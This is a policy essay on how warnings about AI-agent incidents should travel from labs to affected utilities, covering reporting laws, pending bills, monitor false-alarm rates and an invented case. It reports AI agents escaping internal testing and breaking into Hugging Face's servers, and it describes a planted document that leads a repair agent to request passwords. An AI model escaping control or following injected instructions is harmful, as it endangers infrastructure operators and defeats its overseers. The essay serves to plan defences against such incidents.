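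I find the case for a lower threshold more convincing for loss of control than for misbehavior in general, because the summer's known loss-of-control cases were few enough for an office to read. Bommasani and colleagues advised California in 2025 to choose thresholds that suit each policy's purpose and to revise them as the technology changes. By that standard, a duty to warn a victim should have a different threshold from a duty to inform the state. A regulator cares a great deal about whether a model has increased the risk of catastrophe, but Hugging Face only needed to know that somebody's agents were in its servers.

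Arnold and Llerena suggest that events like the Hugging Face break-in may allow more relaxed reporting deadlines, so that a lab can concentrate on containing the problem. This is sensible for the full report to a regulator, as long as the victim is told immediately.

By January 1, 2027, and every year afterwards, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The list leaves out "critical safety incident", the definition that matters for incident reporting, so the recommendations may not address it.

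### After the report arrives

The 24-hour rule is the closest any of the state laws comes to requiring a warning, but it applies only when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Three of the four parts of the definition of a critical safety incident require that harm has already occurred. Suppose an agent has gotten into a power company's controls and could cut the supply to a hospital, but nobody has been harmed yet. The event qualifies only if the agent deceived the lab in the way the fourth part describes. Read literally, the 24-hour rule might not apply until somebody had already died or been injured.

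A responsible lab would call the authorities anyway, but legislators could close the gap by applying the 24-hour rule to any event that involves a lab's model and puts lives at imminent risk, even if it doesn't meet the rest of the definition.

Even when the rule applies, the call goes to the police or another public authority, which then has to work out which company is in danger and whom to phone there. In California and Illinois, officials may send a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security when they do. Private power companies aren't on that list, but officials could probably still phone one with a warning in their own words, since exempting reports from public records requests doesn't ban officials from discussing them. A cautious official might still hesitate to call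 anyone the law doesn't list.

New York gives its office more freedom to share information. When deciding whether to share a report with another government body, the office may consider how severe the incident is, whether the danger continues and whether it needs to coordinate with "other entities", a phrase broad enough to include a utility. New York may also share labs' summaries of the risks from models they use internally. California and Illinois exclude those summaries from their sharing provisions and tell officials to restrict access to them. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing because the summaries may contain the earliest signs of trouble. They also want governments to be able to pass information to vulnerable companies as well as to each other.

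California may already have the connections it needs to pass labs' incident reports to infrastructure operators. The reporting website described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* belongs to the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center. The same center pays for California's public bodies to join the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which serves state and local governments. The center could therefore already have a city-owned water utility on its mailing list. Without a new law, it could write a one-page procedure for forwarding urgent reports to those members, and to the E-ISAC for private power companies.

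The website also accepts reports from the public, so a utility that suspected an AI agent was in its systems could file one. The office must review reports from labs but can choose whether to review others, so the utility might not get a quick answer.

The New York and Illinois laws could help trace an agent to its owner. Both require each of the largest labs to give the state the contact details of three people. An official who receives a victim's report could call every lab on the list and ask whether the agent was theirs. Illinois will publish the names of the labs but not their contacts, so utilities couldn't make the calls themselves. The contacts' job is to answer government questions about the law, so some may be lawyers who aren't available at night.

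Otherwise, the information comes out too late to serve as a warning. All three states will publish yearly summaries with the companies' names removed, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The summaries should help lawmakers see patterns and set better thresholds.

US law requires some companies to notify people outside government after a break-in. California's data breach law, for example, requires a hacked company to tell people whose personal data was stolen. But that duty falls on the company that was hacked. No similar law required OpenAI, whose own agents had done the hacking, to notify Hugging Face.

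### Reports from infrastructure operators

Infrastructure operators have their own reporting duties, which start when an attack reaches them. In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require operators in 16 sectors to report a substantial incident to CISA within 72 hours and a ransom payment within 24 hours, once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA published a draft in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version. In June 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* noted that "reportable incident" still had no settled definition, four years after the law passed. Until the rule takes effect, operators follow their own sectors' requirements, such as the one-hour reporting rule for important grid control systems.

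Unlike the state AI laws, the 2022 law requires CISA to immediately check any report of a continuing threat for technical details that it can anonymize and send to others, along with advice on defense. The law also bars the report itself from being used as evidence in court, which removes one of the main reasons companies hesitate to write things down. The drawback is that someone must be attacked before a warning goes out. If an agent were moving from one power company to the next, the first company would get no warning, though its report might give the second a useful one.

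The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, works in a similar way and is further along. It requires cloud hosts and larger operators in sectors such as energy, transport and drinking water to send an early warning of an incident within 24 hours. An incident can be reportable if it could cause severe disruption, even if it hasn't yet. The national CERT or authority must reply to the operator within 24 hours where possible, and give practical advice if the operator asks.

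NIS2 also gives national CERTs the job of sending early warnings to operators, in near real time if possible. An operator's report can therefore go straight to a body that is supposed to warn the others. The directive's weakness has been slow adoption. Member states had until October 2024 to write it into national law, and in May 2025 the European Commission formally warned 19 of the 27 that they had not finished.

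A lab's report under the AI Act goes to the AI Office instead, which regulates labs and has no comparable duty to alert utilities. It would help if the AI Office forwarded urgent reports to the national CERTs immediately. Arnold and Llerena note that the AI Act permits exchanges with foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements, but somebody has to negotiate these before an emergency.

The AI Act does require companies to notify each other directly of some problems with "high-risk" systems, such as AI used as a safety component in supplying water or electricity. A utility that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the system's provider, and then the authorities. A provider that finds its system breaks the Act's requirements must fix, disable or recall it and inform the organizations using it. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission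 proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, so they are probably not yet in force. They also may not cover the assistant that books a water utility's pump repairs, because a scheduling tool isn't obviously a safety component.

Many other countries have less than this. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to August 31, 2026. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Cross-border exchange of risk information was another clear gap.

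### The bills in Congress

As of December 4, 2026, members of Congress had proposed three major bills on advanced AI, but none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

The FRONTIER Act has the clearest rules on incidents. The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), bears Representative Jay Obernolte's name and is dated July 22, the day after OpenAI's announcement. Its definition of a critical safety incident resembles the states' definitions but drops most of their requirements for harm. According to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the definition covers unauthorized access to a model's weights, loss of control, and deception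 of the developer, as well as actual catastrophes. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* gives the reporting deadline as 72 hours.

Under that version, the Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly have been reportable as a loss of control, regardless of whether it involved deception. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. The report would go to a new under secretary of commerce, who would also write rules and license the organizations that check labs' models. That's a reasonable place for oversight, but a regulator of labs won't necessarily have direct contacts in power companies' control rooms.

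Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a lab releases an advanced model. Approval could keep a dangerous model away from customers, but it would have come too late to stop the agents that escaped during internal testing in July.

Three House members released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)), and the bill is now a discussion draft. Two of its measures, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, could affect warnings. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies, and an evaluator who had heard about the June 27 alert could have challenged the decision to let the test run. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties.

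Liability could encourage warnings or discourage them. A lab that will have to pay for the damage has good reason to warn the victim quickly, because the victim loses less if it closes the account on the first day than if it finds out in a month. But liability would also make the lab's lawyers more reluctant to put the warning in writing. The bill could counter this by reducing what a lab owes if it warned the victim promptly. Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months.

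Another proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), dates from June and would also send reports to the Commerce Department.

Whether a lab reports an incident to California or to the federal government matters little to a power company if the report goes no further. Congress could borrow the 2022 law's instruction to CISA and require the Commerce Department to pass urgent technical details to CISA and the sector ISACs within a few hours. A more direct rule would require the lab to contact any organization whose systems its agent has entered, as soon as it can identify the organization, and to file the government report afterwards.

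A federal rule could also reduce paperwork by letting labs file a single report. Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three bills would override stronger state laws. However, California, New York and Illinois can each let a lab meet its state reporting duty by following a federal rule that is at least as strict. Illinois also requires the federal rule to include comparable independent audits, and New York requires a copy of every report at the same time.

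## Following one warning from a lab to a power company

This case is invented, but some of its details come from real companies' rules. A power company pays a maintenance contractor to look after its substations, the sites where power lines meet and the voltage changes. The contractor uses an AI agent that reads inspection notes, books repairs and adjusts alarm settings. A small software seller built the agent on a lab's model, which the seller buys through a cloud host. At 3:00 on a Saturday morning, a monitor at the lab flags the agent, which began asking for passwords at 2:41 after reading a document that an outsider seems to have planted.

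If the monitor is right, an intruder can change alarm settings at a power company. The lab's night engineer has never heard of the company and can't tell that the warning involves a power company at all.

### Four names for one customer

The lab sees an access key, a string of characters that the seller's software sends with each request. The cloud host can match the key to an account in the software seller's name. The seller can work out which customer was using the agent. Only that customer, the contractor, knows which sites the agent can log in to.

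| Company | What it knows | Whom it may tell | Who answers early on Saturday | Best delay | Worst delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | The key, the times and the agent's requests | The host and the seller, probably in full | An on-call engineer | 20 minutes | 5.5 hours |
| Cloud host | The seller's account and email address | The seller | An abuse desk | 15 minutes | 12 hours |
| Software seller | The contractor's name and what the agent can do | The contractor | Perhaps nobody until Monday | 20 minutes | 36 hours |
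| Contractor | The sites and the agent's login | The power company | Someone with a duty phone | 20 minutes | 4 hours |
| Power company | What the login can reach | Anyone, including the E-ISAC | The control room | 10 minutes | 3.5 hours |

Each delay is the time a company takes to pass the warning on or, for the power company, to act. In the best case, the power company acts at 4:25 a.m., 85 minutes after the alert. In the worst case, it acts at 4:00 p.m. on Monday, 61 hours after the alert. The delays are guesses, except for the lab's worst-case delay, which is about how long OpenAI took to begin stopping its tests on July 19.

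In the worst case, more than half of the delay comes from one email that nobody reads over the weekend. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sends abuse notices to an account's primary email address, and also to a security contact if the customer has added one, according to its *Abuse notice FAQs*. A small company's primary address may belong to whoever set up the billing. If the host gave customers 24 hours to reply, as AWS does, it might stop the agent on Sunday evening, but the power company still wouldn't know why.

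The seller can find the contractor faster if it attaches a user-specific code to each request. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends these codes, which it calls safety identifiers, but doesn't require them. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains that a code lets a lab tell users apart without learning who they are. The lab could quote the code to the seller, which would look it up in seconds. Without a code, the seller has to compare the request times from the lab with its own records.

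The codes also affect how much the lab has to switch off. If the customer supplies codes, OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* allows the company to cut off a single user temporarily, after a human review and warnings. Without codes, the company may cut off the whole organization, which in the example would take the agent away from every contractor the seller serves.

The lab should probably block the key at 3:20, even though no one has found the power company yet. But the intruder may already have copied a password that works without the agent, so the power company still needs the warning.

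### The first alert may go to someone else

The example assumes that the lab can see the agent's requests, which depends on how the seller bought the model. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that, for its most capable models, Anthropic handles the stored requests if a customer uses Anthropic's own platform through AWS. If the customer uses Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for running many companies' models, the requests stay with AWS. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* adds that AWS doesn't share the stored material with the model's maker, and that AWS staff may review what the automatic checks flag.

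This arrangement has already changed once, so an emergency contact list from June could name the wrong company by now. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported in June that customers who wanted that model on Bedrock had to let their requests go to Anthropic for 30 days.

Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, announced on September 1, 2026, describes a newer arrangement in which automatic monitoring sends signs of misuse or stolen credentials straight to the customer. Nobody at Anthropic or the host has to handle them first, which could save the first two calls in the example. However, Anthropic developed the system with large banks and other companies that have security teams, and a small seller might have nobody awake to read the alert.

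### What the law lets each company say

US law makes it easier to pass the warning down the chain than to send it straight to the power company. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that the Stored Communications Act protects users' prompts to an AI model and its responses, much as it protects email. If so, the lab generally can't show the agent's requests to outsiders. But the act, as published by FindLaw, lets a provider disclose a message to its sender or recipient, to a company whose equipment forwards it, and to others if the customer consents. The host and the seller probably fit these exceptions, but the power company probably doesn't until somebody further up the chain consents.

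The act is less strict about account records, so a lab could give those directly to an investor-owned power company. A city-owned company might count as government, and then the lab would need an exception, such as the customer's consent or a life-threatening emergency.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 applies despite other laws, so it probably solves most of this problem as long as Congress keeps renewing it. A lab's lawyers should decide in advance what the night engineer may say with and without that law, so that the engineer doesn't have to work it out at 3:20 on a Saturday.

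### When to act on doubt

Suppose the power company's shift supervisor can cut every outside connection to the substations and send crews to watch the sites over the weekend. Doing both costs $2 million. If there is an intruder and nobody stops it, the damage comes to $200 million.

Call the cost of stopping C, the harm it avoids L, and the probability that the danger is real p. Stopping costs C whether or not there is an intruder. Carrying on costs L if there is one and nothing if there isn't, so on average it costs p × L. Stopping is the cheaper choice when

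p × L > C, or p > C/L = $2 million / $200 million = 1%.

The supervisor should therefore act on a warning that is 95% likely to be wrong. With a 5% chance of real danger, carrying on costs $10 million on average, five times as much as stopping. This is hard in practice, because a needless shutdown is obvious but nobody can prove that a successful one prevented anything. Managers can help by agreeing on the threshold beforehand, so that the supervisor doesn't have to defend it alone.

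L includes only the harm that stopping can still prevent. If the intruder has already done half the damage, L falls to $100 million and the threshold rises to 2%. If cutting the connections might cause a $50 million blackout, C is much larger, and the supervisor should want to be at least 25% sure before cutting them.

A quick check can be worthwhile even when the threshold for disconnecting is low. Suppose the chance of real danger is 5% and a ten-minute phone call would settle the question. The call has a 95% chance of saving the $2 million, so it is worth $1.9 million on average. If a real intruder has a 1% chance of doing its damage during those ten minutes, the delay costs 5% × 1% × $200 million, or $100,000 on average, so the supervisor should call first. If the check took long enough to give a real intruder a 20% chance, the delay would cost $2 million on average, and the supervisor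 should disconnect first.

### Why most alarms are false

The supervisor needs to know how likely the danger is, and can't work that out from the monitor's accuracy alone. Suppose the lab's monitor checks a million sessions a day, and intruders have hijacked ten of them. It catches 99% of the hijacked sessions and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
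| Hijacked sessions (10) | About 10 | Almost none |
| Harmless sessions (999,990) | About 1,000 | About 999,000 |

The monitor is right about 99.9% of sessions, but about 99% of its alarms are false because harmless sessions vastly outnumber harmful ones. A power company with 200 agent sessions a day would get a false alarm about every five days, and its staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

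A second piece of evidence can greatly change the chance that a flagged session is real. Suppose that 60% of the hijacked sessions involve a login from an unfamiliar address, while only 3% of the false alarms do. That leaves about six real cases and 30 false ones, so a flagged session with an unfamiliar login has a one in six chance of being real. The lab may not know where the contractor normally logs in from, but the seller probably does, so it is worth asking in the same call as the warning.

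The lab also doesn't know how much is at stake. Most of the 1,010 flagged sessions would involve something like drafting emails, which would hardly justify a shutdown and a night of phone calls. Sellers could tell the lab which user codes belong to companies that work on essential services, so the night engineer would know which few alerts to phone about.

### A cheap first step

The supervisor could also remove the agent's write access, so that it can still read inspection notes but can't change anything, including alarm settings. Suppose this costs $20,000, mostly for booking repairs by hand, and prevents 90% of the harm, or $180 million. The threshold falls to $20,000 / $180 million, or about 0.011% (one chance in 9,000). Even an unchecked alert from the monitor, with its 1% chance of being real, is far above that.

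Removing write access also makes cutting every connection harder to justify. Only $20 million of possible harm remains, mainly from passwords the intruder may have copied, so spending $2 million to cut the connections is worthwhile only if the chance of a real intrusion is above 10%. If the supervisor has only the monitor's alert, they should remove write access and wait for more information. Once the seller reports an unfamiliar login and the chance rises to one in six, they should cut the connections too.

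Labs already use mild first steps of this kind. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes holding back a model's answer while further checks run, and reserves blocking for stronger cases. A power company needs to prepare for its own version by giving the agent a separate login. If the agent shares a login with the contractor's technicians, removing its write access also removes theirs.

### The FBI's false warning of November 2021

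Late on Friday, November 12, 2021, emails warning of a fake cyberattack began arriving from an FBI address. They went to about 100,000 people. The subject line was "Urgent: Threat actor in systems", and the message ended with the name of the Department of Homeland Security, according to NPR's *Hackers sent spam emails from FBI accounts, agency confirms* (2021).

A careful recipient might have trusted the message more after checking it. The security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2021) examined the headers, which record where an email came from, and found that it had come from the FBI's own internet address. The bureau ran a website for sharing information with police forces, and its sign-up page let a visitor rewrite the confirmation email that the FBI's server then sent. The person who claimed responsibility said they could have used the flaw to "trick companies into handing over data".

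On Saturday the FBI confirmed that the emails were fake, said it had taken the equipment offline, and advised people to be cautious of unknown senders. That advice was of little use against these emails because they came from an FBI domain. On Sunday the FBI explained the fault and said it had told its partners to disregard the messages. *External Email System FBI Compromised* (Stevens, 2021) recommended scrutinizing everything that had arrived from that domain over the weekend. This was sensible, but it would also have put any genuine FBI warning sent from there that weekend under suspicion.

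### Hawaii's false missile alert of January 2018

Hawaii's false missile alert came from authorized staff using the official system. Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, reconstructed the event for the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees the alerting systems. At 8:05 on the morning of January 13, a supervisor at the state's emergency agency started an unannounced drill by playing a recorded phone message. The recording began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also included the words "this is not a drill". One officer reported hearing only "this is not a drill", and at 8:07 sent a live missile alert to phones, televisions and radios across the state.

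Several safeguards were missing. The day shift's supervisor had misunderstood the plan and was in the wrong place. The software used the same screen for tests and real alerts, and it showed the same prompt before sending either: "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?" One person could answer yes without asking a colleague.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The officer sends the alert |
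| 8:09 | The agency's director tells the governor it is false |
| 8:12 | The agency stops the systems from repeating the alert, which doesn't produce an all-clear |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on social media |
| 8:24 | The governor, who hadn't known the password to his Twitter account, shares the correction |
| 8:30 | The agency phones the federal emergency agency, whose staff take 45 seconds to agree on the type of correction |
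| 8:45 | A correction reaches the public through the systems that carried the alert |

The agency knew about the mistake within two minutes but took another 36 to correct it properly. It had never planned for a false alert, so it had no correction ready to send. It later wrote one and began requiring two people to send any test or real alert (Hawaii Department of Defense, *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert*, 2018).

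A lab could easily copy both changes. A second engineer can read a warning before it goes out in a minute or so, if they are checking for mistakes and don't need a manager's permission. The lab should also keep a draft correction and a list of everyone it warned. Otherwise a power company could spend the weekend running its substations by hand because of a warning the lab had already dismissed.

### What the power company must be able to check

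The FBI's false warning would have passed a check on where it came from, and Hawaii's would have passed a check on who sent it. A power company needs to check more than that:

- It should confirm the sender by calling a number it already had, never one in the message. Nuclear plants can also use a secret code, but a code wouldn't have caught Hawaii's mistake.
- The first line should state whether the warning is real or an exercise. Drills should never use the wording of a real warning.
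- The warning should mention something the power company can find in its own records, such as a login name and a time. This helps even if the sender is a stranger. An intruder who is already inside could know the same details, so the phone call is still necessary.
- The requested step should be safe to take if the warning turns out to be false. An intruder might forge a warning to get the power company to turn off its own monitoring. Staff can afford to remove an agent's write access on weak evidence, but they should refuse to install a program, reveal a password or disable an alarm because of a message.

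### The shortest usable message

The contractor could read this message to the control room in about half a minute.

| Field | Message | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Status | This is a real warning, not an exercise. It is warning 1, sent Saturday at 4:15 a.m. | Contractor |
| Danger | An intruder may be steering our repair agent. | Lab |
| Where to look | It uses the login "maint-agent-07" and has acted oddly since 2:41. | Contractor and lab |
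| What to do | Remove that login's permission to change settings now. | Contractor |
| What you will lose | You will have to book repairs by hand. Nothing else should stop. | Software seller and contractor |
| How sure we are | There is about a one in six chance that this is real. | Lab and software seller |
| How to check | Call us back on the number in your emergency plan. | Power company and contractor |
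| Next update | We will call at 5:00, even if nothing has changed. | Contractor |

The probability matters because the power company knows how much harm each possible response could do to its operations, and the lab doesn't. A warning that mentioned only "suspicious activity" would leave the supervisor guessing whether to remove write access or cut every connection. The estimate of one chance in six is rough, but it is above both thresholds.

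No company in the chain could have written the whole message at 3:20. The lab knew when the agent had asked for passwords, but it didn't know the name of the login or what would stop working without it. The lab should immediately send what it has. Each company can then add the fields it knows and pass on the rest word for word, along with the lab's phone number, so that the power company can question the people who saw the original alert.
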